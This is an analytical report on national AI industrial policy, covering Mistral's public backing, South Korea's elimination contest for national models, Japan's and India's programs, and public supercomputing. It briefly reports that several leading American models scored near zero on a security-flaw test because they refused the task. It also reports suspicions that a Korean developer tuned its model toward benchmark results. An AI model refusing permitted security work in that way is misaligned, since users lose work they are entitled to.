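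A related agreement could help an Emirati developer more. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* describes a quota of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, of which G42 gets a fifth and American companies the rest. If G42's 100,000 chips matched the newest ones in Abilene, they would add about 250,000 H100-equivalents a year. That is 40 percent of what SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025, and would be a useful start for a developer. But if G42 puts its share into the Stargate site, it will be renting capacity to OpenAI instead of competing with it.

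South Korea's main role is to supply memory chips, although the partners also want to expand data centers there. *AI in South Korea* recommends that the country keep its own models for areas tied to national security and let businesses use "frontier AI providers" for the rest. The advice favors OpenAI, one of those providers. If Korean companies followed this advice, Korea's own developers would lose many of the customers who could help pay for their next models.

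OpenAI and SoftBank have a 50–50 joint venture in Japan to sell AI services to businesses, according to Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker*. OpenAI paused its British Stargate project in 2026 because of regulation and high energy costs, and ServerNews reports that a Norwegian Stargate project also had problems.

None of these branches has produced a new frontier developer. Through them, foreign companies have become OpenAI's landlords, suppliers, resellers and customers. A host country might later use a data center for its own models, especially if a local company owns the chips, as G42 probably will. But it would first have to end OpenAI's right to use the chips or wait for that right to expire, and it would still need researchers who can train a frontier model.

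## What French and European backing has done for Mistral

France has courted foreign data centers, but it has also backed a French developer, Mistral. Three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded the company in Paris in April 2023. Downing (2026) reports in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that Mistral's Large 4, launched in October 2026, is the best model from outside the United States and China.

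### Public help and private money

| Date | Support | Provider | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Investment in the first funding round | Bpifrance, France's public investment bank | Undisclosed part of €105 million |
| 2023 | Supercomputer time for Mistral's first model | Leonardo, a European public supercomputer in Italy | Undisclosed |
| November 2023 | Pressure for lighter EU rules on general-purpose models | France, Germany and Italy | None |
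| February 2025 | Call to download Le Chat, Mistral's chatbot | President Emmanuel Macron | None |
| May 2025 | Plan for a 1.4-gigawatt data center campus near Paris | Bpifrance, with Nvidia and the Emirati investor MGX | Undisclosed share |
| November 2025 | Plan to bring Mistral's AI into public administration | France and Germany, with the software company SAP | Undisclosed |
| January 2026 | Framework contract for the armed forces | French defense ministry | Undisclosed |
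| March 2026 | Loan to buy Nvidia chips | Seven banks, including Bpifrance | Undisclosed part of $830 million |
| September 2026 | Investment in the fourth large funding round | Scaleup Europe Fund, Bpifrance and Luxembourg | Undisclosed part of €3 billion |

The September round valued Mistral at more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* names Samsung as the lead investor and the Scaleup Europe Fund as one of two co-leads. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, describes the fund as the European Commission's, but the private firm EQT manages it and private investors supply part of its money.

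If the three public or partly public investors provided a third of the round, their €1 billion would still be less than the €1.3 billion that ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, invested a year earlier. ASML's money was European but private, and it made up about three-quarters of the earlier round.

The effect of public contracts is harder to assess because the ministries have not published what they pay. These contracts are probably not Mistral's main source of income, since Nolan (2026), in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, puts the share of revenue from outside Europe at about 40 percent, and its European customers include large companies such as Airbus. The military contract may matter more as a reference for other cautious buyers than as revenue, much as the Pentagon's vetting served as a reference for Anthropic.

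Political promotion seems to have done little for Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat. Five months after Macron's appeal, it had less than 4 percent of the French market, according to Public AI. France has also offered data center builders faster grid connections at selected sites, but foreign companies can use those too, so Mistral gains no particular advantage.

### How far Mistral is from the frontier

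The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. Large 4 scores 26 (Artificial Analysis, *Mistral*). The American scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The other scores come from the October edition of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026), which used slightly different tests.

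| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI, United States | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google, United States | 61 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic, United States | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (Zhipu), China | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 26 |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks above all of these. Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small, cheap model, beats Large 4 by 10 points. The score of 38 that Downing reports for Large 4 comes from an older, easier version of the index.

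Mistral is closer on coding. With a coding agent, Large 4 scores 48 on a separate index, against 59 for Gemini 4 Neon and 58 for Claude Fable 5.2. Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, partly because it scored 19.7 percent on the FrontierCode 2.0 test, just ahead of DeepSeek's 19.3 percent. However, when Artificial Analysis ran the test with its own software, an October version of the DeepSeek model scored 28 percent. The two setups differ, so these results don't show which model is better, but they make Mistral's claim doubtful.

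Large 4 also does well at finding and fixing security flaws. It scored 82 percent on one such test, the highest of any model, but Maier (2026) points out in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that several leading American models scored near zero because they refused the task.

Mistral is improving quickly from a low base. Its previous model, Medium 3.5, scores only 5 on the Intelligence Index. Since Large 4 launched in October, three more weeks of training have raised its score on one coding test from 28 to 41 percent, but added only one point to its overall score.

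Money and computing power explain much of the remaining gap. Mistral's valuation is about $25 billion, around 3 percent of OpenAI's $852 billion in March 2026. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February. Maier reports that Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. If each matches two and a half H100s, as the newest chips at Abilene roughly do, the total equals about 9,500 H100s. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American developers that Epoch AI compared, had about 65 times as much computing power at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had more than 180 times as much.

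That comparison is a little unfair, because it compares Mistral's training chips with everything the Americans used. The March loan was to pay for 13,800 chips, or about 35,000 H100-equivalents. Mistral plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold over the next year. If it starts with about 35,000 H100-equivalents, it will reach some 207,000, a third of what SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025, and the American developers will have grown by then.

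### What independence Mistral offers

Mistral runs on American chips, and its shareholders include the chipmaker Nvidia and the American investment firms Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Lightspeed. It trained Large 4 in its own European data centers, but Nolan reports that it still relies partly on American cloud companies and has expanded a partnership with Microsoft. If the United States stopped chip exports to France, Mistral could keep using the chips it has, but the lack of new ones would weaken its next models.

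Because Large 4 has open weights, a ministry can copy the model onto its own machines, adapt it with secret documents, and keep the same version even if a foreign company buys Mistral. A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can change it, restrict it or switch it off. The control that open weights give appealed to European customers after the US Commerce Department briefly cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos model in June 2026.

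Self-hosting Large 4 takes at least six chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, because its roughly 1.05 trillion parameters fill about a terabyte when stored at one byte each. The license lets a ministry use and modify the model for free, but a company needs Mistral's permission to offer it to others as a service. Having the weights doesn't enable anyone to stop misuse elsewhere, since, as Maier notes, anyone can train the safeguards away once the weights are public.

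France gets no exclusive benefit from the weights it helped to pay for, because a German or Brazilian ministry can download them too. A ministry willing to use a Chinese model could get the same control, with a higher-scoring model, from DeepSeek's weights. French support can buy some influence over future versions and a supplier that a defense ministry finds easier to trust.

### The October dispute about quitting

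In October 2026 European politicians and executives argued openly about whether Europe should stop trying to build frontier models. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and the head of Legora, a Swedish company that sells AI software to lawyers, argued that the gains lie in using frontier AI rather than building it. On this view, a hospital or a carmaker can become more productive with whichever model is best, and Europe would do better to spend its money helping them adopt it. Legora has an interest in this view because it builds on other developers' models and wants the best ones available.

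The cost of catching up strengthens their case. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that a coalition of mid-sized powers would need about $500 billion over four years, including at least 3 million advanced chips, nearly 800 times as many as Mistral used to train Large 4. He admits that his figures are rough, but even a tenth of that sum would be many times Mistral's last funding round. He also argues that being second-best may not pay, citing SpaceXAI's rental of computing to Anthropic as an example.

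Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, replied in an essay that leaving frontier models to the United States and China would be "a fundamental mistake". He argued that Europe had done the same with the internet and now pays American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year. Whoever owns a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions stay available. A few days later, he said that if Europe quits, it will get "leftovers", and applications built on foreign models will worsen its trade balance.

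Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, made a similar point. He argued that software companies now spend part of their budgets on AI models instead of engineers' salaries, and that if the models are American, money that used to pay wages in Europe goes abroad.

The trade argument is weaker than it looks, because part of what customers pay Mistral goes to Nvidia for chips, and European companies can download Chinese models for free. Mensch and Kutylowski both sell models, so they too have an interest in the answer.

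Mensch's point about control is stronger, because it doesn't require Mistral to be the best. Suppose an American model is worth 100 to a ministry and Large 4 is worth 60. If Washington cuts off the American model, a ministry that can switch to Large 4 loses 40 instead of 100. Chinese open-weight models may already offer a better fallback, so the case for Mistral depends on how many customers would refuse them, as armed forces probably would but a furniture maker might not.

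Leicht rejects the middle course Europe is taking. He thinks negotiating reliable access to American AI is still the best option. But if frontier AI proves decisive and the United States stays unpredictable, he argues, only a full attempt to reach the frontier would help, and anything less is "sovereignty theatre". His argument depends on the best model giving its owner an overwhelming advantage. If a good model a year or two old is enough for most public services, a developer like Mistral is worth having even if it never catches up.

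### Did backing Mistral hurt other Europeans?

Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, was once Germany's rival to OpenAI. In November 2023 it announced a financing package of more than $500 million, mostly from German companies, and the state of Baden-Württemberg used its software in government offices. In 2024 it stopped competing to build large general models. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that having a European language model was not enough of a business. In spring 2026 it agreed to merge with Cohere, a larger Canadian developer.

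Public backing for Mistral probably did not cause that retreat. Mistral had raised about €1.1 billion by September 2024, but American investment firms had led every round, and most of the public help in the table came later. Germany had also sought lighter EU rules alongside France, which would have helped Aleph Alpha as much as Mistral. Competition from Mistral may well have hurt Aleph Alpha, and free models from Meta did too, but this competition was mainly private. The 2025 plan for Franco-German public administration could have done more harm to a German rival if one had still been training frontier-sized models.

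One objection to public support is that a foreign company may buy the developer, as AMD did with Silo AI in 2024 for about $665 million. Silo had trained its models on a Finnish public supercomputer, and Finland lost control of the team and its future work after the sale. But Silo had already released models openly, and AMD could not withdraw them. Requiring open release in return for public support therefore limits what a state can lose in a takeover, though it doesn't keep the researchers.

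Mistral would be harder to sell. France screens foreign purchases of AI companies and could block a buyer from outside the European Union. The price would also deter many buyers. In June 2026 Leicht guessed that about $25 billion would buy the useful half of the sector outside the United States and China, and by September Mistral alone was worth about that much. Its venture investors will still want to sell their shares one day, and if France refuses a foreign buyer, they will need a stock market listing or a European company with enough money.

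European companies with narrower aims have done better than Aleph Alpha. Leicht mentions Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, and ElevenLabs, which makes voice models, as valuable concentrations of talent. Support for Mistral did not prevent their growth, perhaps because they need less computing and mostly sell different products. Public AI is more pessimistic about new general-purpose developers, and lists LightOn, another French company, among those with too little economic incentive to build competitive frontier models.

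Public AI and Leicht both propose pooling the existing teams, including Mistral's, into one multinational developer. If this worked, Europe would have fewer second-tier developers and the world would have one more frontier developer.

### Would Mistral exist without the state?

Mistral would probably exist without French and European backing. Its founders raised €105 million within weeks of starting because investors wanted former DeepMind and Meta researchers, and private firms led that round and the larger ones that followed. Computing time on the Leonardo supercomputer helped the company when it was new, but Mistral could have rented the same chips.

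The state may have had more effect on Mistral's size and what it sells. Mensch presents Mistral as a global company, not just a regional champion, but its main selling point is that customers control their own AI, an idea governments have done much to promote. Without public customers and lenders, Mistral might have specialized, as Aleph Alpha did, instead of training a trillion-parameter model.

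Even so, Mistral does not add to the number of frontier developers if "frontier" means matching the best current models. It is a capable second-tier developer, but its scores on the Intelligence Index are less than half the leading ones, which puts it below any reasonable cutoff. To reach the frontier, it would need to raise sums like its €3 billion round many times over, and at that scale European governments would have to decide whether to become its main investors.

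## How South Korea's elimination contest for national AI models works

France mostly backed a company that private investors had already chosen. South Korea had several developers and no clear leader, so its Ministry of Science and ICT set up a contest in June 2025. The ministry would fund several teams at first and drop some at each evaluation, a method called down-selection. The goal was for the winning models to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's best models from the previous six months, according to 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*.

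In August 2025 the ministry chose five of the fifteen groups of companies that had applied. The leaders of the five were the internet company Naver's cloud business, the phone company SK Telecom, the LG group's AI laboratory, the game maker NC's AI business and the startup Upstage. The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI…* reports that Kakao and KT, two of the country's best-known technology companies, applied and lost. The ministry planned to drop one team about every six months until two remained, then support those two through 2027.

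According to *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), the government supported the teams in the first round with chips, data and recruitment funding. It rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver, two of the five teams, and lent them to the other three. It spent about $45 million on data, mostly books, news articles and broadcasts that all five could use. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, which only Upstage accepted. The whole contest has a budget of about $350 million, less than a fifth of Public AI's figure for the cost of one leading model in 2025.

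### The January cut and the independence rule

The ministry judged the first models in January 2026. LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points out of 100, against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. The ministry cut NC AI, which came last, and then disqualified Naver Cloud because it judged that Naver's model was not independent enough.

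Naver had taken its encoders, the components that turn images or sound into numbers a language model can process, from the Chinese company Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. The contest let teams borrow open-source designs but required them to train every component from scratch. Kan and colleagues report that the government settled this rule only after the teams had submitted their models. Naver said it had its own encoders that it could use instead, but it accepted the decision and did not try to return.

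The rule does little for Korea's independence in the short run, since nobody can withdraw an open-weight encoder that a team has already downloaded. The better argument for it is that a country needs people who have trained each part of a model if it wants to keep building models without foreign help. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said teams had to prove they had this experience. But the ministry could have tested Naver's skill by giving it a few weeks to replace the encoders, and would have kept one of the country's most experienced developers in the contest.

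With two teams gone, the contest was one short of the planned four, so the ministry held another competition for the empty place, much as NASA did when it replaced Rocketplane Kistler in its cargo program. Motif Technologies, a startup with fewer than 30 employees, won. Five of the eight people who chose Motif had sat on earlier panels, according to 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여*, so their preferences counted more than once.

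### How Motif came last in August

In August 2026 the ministry scored the four teams' new models out of 100. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, with 25 from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 15 from tests by the National Information Society Agency, a Korean public body. Ten outside experts gave up to 35 points. User ratings counted for the other 25, with up to 15 from 49 people who work with AI and up to 10 from a panel of 185 members of the public.

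The averages and gaps below come from Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026), and Motif's scores come from Han (2026), in *[Exclusive] Second Round of Dokpamo*.

| Part of the score | Maximum | Average of the four | Gap between first and last | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 | 24.6 (first) |
| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 | 27.1 (last) |
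| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 | 14.1 (last) |

Motif led the other teams by at least 10 points on the Intelligence Index but finished last overall, based on the total scores in Kim (2026), *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*.

| Team | Intelligence Index | Total out of 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 70.6 | Advanced |
| Upstage | 37 | 69.9 | Advanced |
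| LG AI Research | 31 | 69.0 | Advanced |
| Motif | 47 | 65.8 | Eliminated |

The ministry gave a quarter of a point for each point on the index, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG became a 4-point lead. Motif also came last on the Korean agency's tests, which reduced its benchmark lead over the average of the three survivors to 2.8 points. It scored 2.3 points below that average with the experts and 4.7 below it with the users. Motif finished 3.2 points behind LG, so matching the survivors' average with users would have put it through, although Ryu told reporters that no single category was decisive.

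On August 27 Motif filed a formal objection. According to Lee's *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026), the company requested the detailed scores and the experts' reasons, and asked whether the users had known which company made each model. It also complained that the formula had shrunk its lead. The ministry published the detailed scores that evening but dismissed the objection on September 10. 이데일리's *[단독] 6장 입장문 냈는데…독파모 이의제기에 돌아온 정부 답변은 ‘기각’ 한줄* (2026) reports that Motif had sent a six-page statement and received only the word "dismissed".

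Motif complained about the formula, but it would still have finished last if the ministry had given the full 25 points to the world's best model, which scored 63 on the index at the time. Motif's lead over LG on this measure would have grown from 4 points to about 6.3, leaving it just under a point behind overall. It would have placed third only under a more generous scale, such as one that gave the best Korean model full marks.

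The complaint about the users is stronger, because they knew which company had made each model, and far more Koreans know SK Telecom and LG than a startup founded in 2025. In November the ministry and the remaining teams were discussing whether to hide the companies' names in the next round, according to 김 (2026), in *[단독] 독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토*.

The experts' criteria may also have favored large companies. Kan and colleagues report that the panel graded "future plans" and "ecosystem impact", among other things. The experts praised SK Telecom because large commercial services already used its model, and Upstage because it had connected its model to the web portal Daum and worked with a Korean chipmaker. A company of 30 people can hardly gain such users and partners within six months.

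Lee Seung-hyun (2026), in *[시론] 모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*, defends the result. He points out that the Intelligence Index tests only English text, and argues that if it decided the contest, Korea would spend its budget trying to rise in a private American company's ranking. He concedes that ten experts' written opinions are weak evidence for 35 points, and wants the state to measure usability by how often a model completes set tasks.

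Some in the industry suspected that Motif had trained its model specifically to do well on the index. AfterQuery, an American company that sells data for improving weak benchmark results, described itself as Motif's only data partner, according to 서 (2026), in *[단독] '독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변*. AfterQuery advertised Motif's results on tests that include two from the index. Motif's chief executive replied that any model needs such data to become generally useful as an agent. Artificial Analysis found no sign of systematic memorization, but it sees only a model's answers, so it cannot check how the developer trained the model.

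Such training could explain part of Motif's lead, but probably not all of it. Kan and colleagues argue that a 10-point gap on the index has almost always meant a clearly more capable model, and they call Motif's model the best open-weight model from outside China. Downing ranks Mistral's Large 4 as the best model from outside the United States and China. Large 4 later scored 38 on an older version of the index, so Motif's model may have been better, but the index changes too often to be sure.

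None of the four teams was near the frontier. Meeting the ministry's 95 percent goal would have taken more than 57 points, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). By this measure, Motif came closest, with about 75 percent of the leading model's score, but the ministry dropped it and kept teams with between 49 and 59 percent.

### What happened to the losers

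Motif said after its elimination that it would keep developing models, but it will have to do so without public chips. Those chips cost the government about 40 billion won (roughly $30 million) per team for six months, more than the $17 million Motif had raised from investors. But Kan and colleagues estimate that all the computing for Motif's latest model, including experiments, cost only about $15 million, which one new investor could cover. They worry that Motif may have to move abroad to find the money, which would reduce the number of developers in Korea but not worldwide.

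Naver depended less on the contest. It had trained language models before ChatGPT appeared, and it was renting chips to the government rather than borrowing them. It is still investing in AI and is now building a one-gigawatt data center, but it could rent that capacity to other developers instead of training large models of its own. Elimination probably hurt NC AI more, because it had relied on borrowed chips.

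Companies that lost could also receive other public money. In August 2026 the government chose groups led by Kakao, KT and SK Telecom to offer chatbots and agents that use Korean models to the public. Two of these three lead companies had failed to enter the contest. The ministry planned to spend 250 billion won on this service in 2027, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. That is more than the 200 billion won it announced for all five contest teams in 2025.

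Damage to a company's reputation is harder to measure. Ryu admitted that the contest had created "a stigma" for the companies it eliminated, but called this an unavoidable risk of intense competition for limited resources. Finishing last can hurt a startup most, because investors and customers have little else to judge it by, though Motif can also cite its index score.

### What a government gains and loses by eliminating teams slowly

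An elimination contest lets officials see what each team can do before they commit most of the money, but they have to split scarce chips among teams they will later drop. Suppose a government has 3,000 chips for two years and runs four six-month rounds. It splits the chips equally among five teams in the first round, then four, three and two. A team that survives to the end gets 600 chips in the first round, then 750, 1,000 and 1,500, or 32 percent of the total computing over the two years.

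If officials picked one team at the start, it would get all the support, but they would have to guess which team was best. If they gave five teams a first round and then kept only one, that team would get 80 percent. Giving many teams a first round therefore reduces the winner's share much less than keeping several teams in the later rounds.

Korea's results show that eliminating teams so quickly is risky, because developers replace their models every few months and a single round is a poor guide to how a team's next model will perform. LG AI Research won the January round with the highest scores from both experts and users, and also led the widely used international tests. Seven months later, its next model had the lowest Intelligence Index score of the four. Motif, which had the highest, wasn't one of the original five teams. The ministry changed some of its tests between the rounds, so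 the scores are not directly comparable.

Having several teams can also bring benefits besides producing a winner. In *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026), an industry official said that the contest had enlarged the country's pool of skilled people. Researchers who learned to train a large model on a losing team can still use that skill elsewhere.

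In August, usability counted for 40 points, 25 from users and 15 from experts, as much as all the benchmarks combined. A team could therefore raise its score by building a better app around its model or finding a well-known partner, as well as by training a better model. This scoring is much better suited to getting people to use Korean models than to reaching the frontier.

The survivors also have a say in the rules for the next round. A representative of one of them argued that benchmarks should count for less because a fairly small model can score well by focusing on a few of them, according to 서 (2026), in *[단독] 과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"*. The argument has some merit, but it comes from a company that had just trailed Motif on the index. Consulting the teams makes it harder for them to object later, but it also lets companies that did well under the old rules try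 to keep the parts that helped them.

### The change of course in October 2026

The ministry originally planned to choose the two finalists by the end of 2026, but the third round now runs until late January 2027, and the final decision is due in mid-February. The prize may matter less by then than when the contest began, because the ministry announced a separate and much larger frontier project in October 2026.

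| | Third round of the contest | Frontier project |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Three teams, then two | Undecided, possibly one joint company |
| Chips | About 1,000 Nvidia B200s per team | 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubins |
| Government money | About 120 billion won for chips over six months | 4.7 trillion won in the October plan |
| Form of support | Borrowed chips and shared data | Purchase of shares, with matching private money |
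| Goal | 95 percent of the best recent models | Close to the best Chinese open-weight models |

The 120 billion won reported in 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]* covers chip rental for all three teams. The frontier project would spend about 3.9 trillion won on chips alone, more than 30 times as much. This comparison exaggerates the change somewhat, because the government would be buying chips that can run for years rather than renting them. Renting the contest's 3,000 chips for four years at the same price would cost 960 billion won, about a quarter of the cost of the new ones. The increase in chips per developer is larger. If the whole project goes to a single company, it will have ten times as many chips as each contest team has now, and they will be newer and faster.

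The ministry's main reason is that developers can't catch up while sharing scarce chips, and the contest teams agreed. The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, gave parliament another reason for the project's form. The ministry first considered giving the frontier work to the contest's two finalists, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*, but raising a company's support from 1,000 chips to 10,000 would have invited accusations of favoritism. The ministry therefore decided to invite new applications and to buy shares instead of giving grants.

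An open competition makes the choice fairer, and shares in the winner may let the public recover some of its money. But the winner will still receive far more help than any other Korean developer, and the government will have a financial interest in its success. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, put the total funding at 16 trillion won, including 11 trillion from private investors. He warned that giving one company that much capital could amount to a monopoly privilege, and that the government might press businesses to contribute.

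Other critics doubt that the two projects can coexist. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, said that if the frontier project succeeds, companies and public bodies will probably use its model instead of the contest's, so there may be little reason to continue the contest. Bae argues that many industries need cheaper, faster or more secure models rather than the most capable one. That is a good reason to support specialized developers, but the ministry designed the contest for a different purpose. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, rejected the explanation that the world had changed. He wrote that American and Chinese models were already advancing quickly in 2025 and that "what was lacking was our strategy."

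The three remaining teams face a timing problem because the ministry planned to invite applications for the frontier project in December, two months before it chooses the contest's winners. The finalists will not enter the frontier project automatically, though the ministry may give them some priority. Companies outside the contest can also apply, presumably including former contestants Naver and Motif.

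The new goal is less ambitious than the word "frontier" suggests. Ryu told 이 that matching the richest American companies was unrealistic, but that a model close to China's best open ones might be possible. In the Intelligence Index's autumn results, the top Chinese model scored about three-quarters as high as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Motif's August score was about as far behind the leader, though the tests have changed since then. Korea could therefore meet its new target and still have no frontier developer under a strict definition.

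Parliament passed the 2027 budget on December 2. It includes 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and researchers to develop a top-level model, according to 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*. The ministry had not yet chosen any company for the project and did not expect to before February. Some in the industry worried that the money would go mainly to large organizations. Ko Byoung-chul, a professor at Keimyung University, proposed reserving some of the government's chips for smaller companies and universities. This would help more developers survive, but would leave fewer chips for the attempt to catch up.

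### Support without a knockout in Japan and India

Japan's GENIAC program, which began in 2024, helps groups of developers pay for computing. The government runs it in successive rounds, and companies can apply again. They do not have to outscore one another to keep their support during a round. Project descriptions from NEDO, the public agency that funds the work, show that the developers vary. ABEJA planned to build business language models with fewer than 50 billion parameters by further training existing models, while AIdeaLab worked on generating video. ABEJA's approach would have broken the rule that removed Naver from the Korean contest. NEDO also describes a later project in which ABEJA turned to models that handle long documents and carry out tasks for companies.

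India's government supports model developers through the IndiaAI Mission. In 2025 it first chose the startup Sarvam and gave it access to 4,096 H100 chips, then added other developers until there were about a dozen. Korea's first round had about 3,000 H100-equivalents to lend to three teams, or 1,000 each if they shared them equally. India gave Sarvam access to more computing than Korea gave any of those teams, and did not require Sarvam to beat the other developers in a public contest.

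Programs like these avoid several of the Korean contest's problems. They don't officially rank any company last, and a video developer doesn't have to compete with a language developer on the same test. But officials have to judge applications partly on promises, and nothing forces them to move chips from weak projects to strong ones. Neither program has yet produced a frontier developer. GENIAC mostly supports companies with narrower aims, and these companies can do useful work with a few hundred chips. A Japanese company that wanted to match the best general models would need many times more, and the government would then face the same choice as Korea between spreading its chips across companies and concentrating them.

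## Whether public research computing lets more developers reach the frontier

Japan and India give chips to selected developers, whereas public research computing spreads them among many more users. Governments buy or rent supercomputers and lend time on them, usually for free, to applicants whose proposals pass a review. A developer that can't afford its own chips could in principle train a model this way, but it would have to share the machine with fusion physicists, medical researchers and many other users.

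### What governments have bought

Europe's most powerful public supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly equal to one H100 for training. It ranked among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). EuroHPC, the partnership through which the European Union and its member states buy supercomputers, expects another machine of this class, Alice Recoque, in 2027. It also runs "AI factories", which combine computer time with data and technical help, and had chosen 19 of them by October 2025.

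The EU's planned AI gigafactories would be far bigger, with around 100,000 advanced chips each in the original plan. Bidding for up to seven sites opened in July 2026. The target is more than €10 billion of public money and another €20 billion from private investors (Telecompaper, *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*), but only about €1 billion was committed when bidding opened (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). The European Commission wants the sites to be operating by mid-2028 (Euronews, 2026, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*).

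Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) depends mainly on Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 GH200 chips, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) says the government has promised more than £1 billion to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030.

South Korea is spending 1.46 trillion won ($1.1 billion) on about 13,000 chips, which three cloud companies operate. *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026) lists 7,656 B200s at NHN Cloud, 2,424 B200s at Kakao and 3,056 older H200s at Naver. The government keeps just over 10,000 of the chips for its own projects, including the contest for national models, and the companies use the rest.

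The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) works differently because companies donate much of its computing. The National Science Foundation lists $24 million of computing from Nvidia and $20 million of cloud credits from Microsoft. The program began as a pilot in January 2024 and is now becoming permanent. In September 2026 the foundation awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations center (Bruch, 2026, in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The award funds a common portal, training and user support rather than a new supercomputer. When the foundation first announced the center, Congress had not yet authorized a full-scale version of NAIRR, according to FedScoop.

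The National Science Foundation puts NAIRR's total capacity at about 3.77 exaFLOPS (3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations a second), according to *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a post by Granted AI, which sells grant-writing services. If this is the rated speed for the arithmetic used in AI training, it equals roughly 4,000 H100s.

CalCompute, California's proposed public computing cluster, is still at the design stage. The state's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, calls for a consortium to plan the cluster and report by January 1, 2027. The law provided no money or chips, and it made the plan conditional on later funding.

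### Who gets the chips, and for how long

Most programs measure their awards in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour.

| Program | Who may apply | Size of award | Length | May companies train commercial models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Universities, nonprofits, public agencies, and startups with federal grants | Depends on the machine | 12 months | Only if they can publish the results |
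| EuroHPC AI factories | Researchers, startups and other companies | More than 50,000 GPU-hours in the largest category | Up to 12 months | Yes |
| AIRR open access | Universities, public bodies and companies | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours | 6 or 12 months | Yes, if they pay part of the project's cost |
| AIRR for startups | Startups doing AI research in Britain | Up to 1 million GPU-hours | Varies | Yes |
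| South Korea | Universities, institutes and companies | Depends on the proposal | Varies | Yes |

Granted AI says that all results from NAIRR, the American program, must be open and publishable, so a developer that wants to keep its methods secret would have little use for it. ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a call for proposals from Argonne National Laboratory's computing facility, also describes the program's terms.

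Britain's rules are more open to companies, but what UKRI's *AI open access call* offers falls far short of what a frontier developer needs. The largest award, 1.4 million GPU-hours, is enough to run 160 chips continuously for a year, and the whole round offered 8 million. Usage quotas spread each project's work over its lifetime, so a team can't use thousands of chips at once, and the government may pause a project for more urgent work. Applicants also review one another's proposals, so a company could have to show its commercial plans to a competitor.

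Companies must also pay part of the project's cost. If a small company is developing a product, free computing can cover at most 45 percent of that cost. If 1.4 million GPU-hours are worth £2 each, or £2.8 million in total, the project must cost at least £6.2 million, and the company must find the other £3.4 million.

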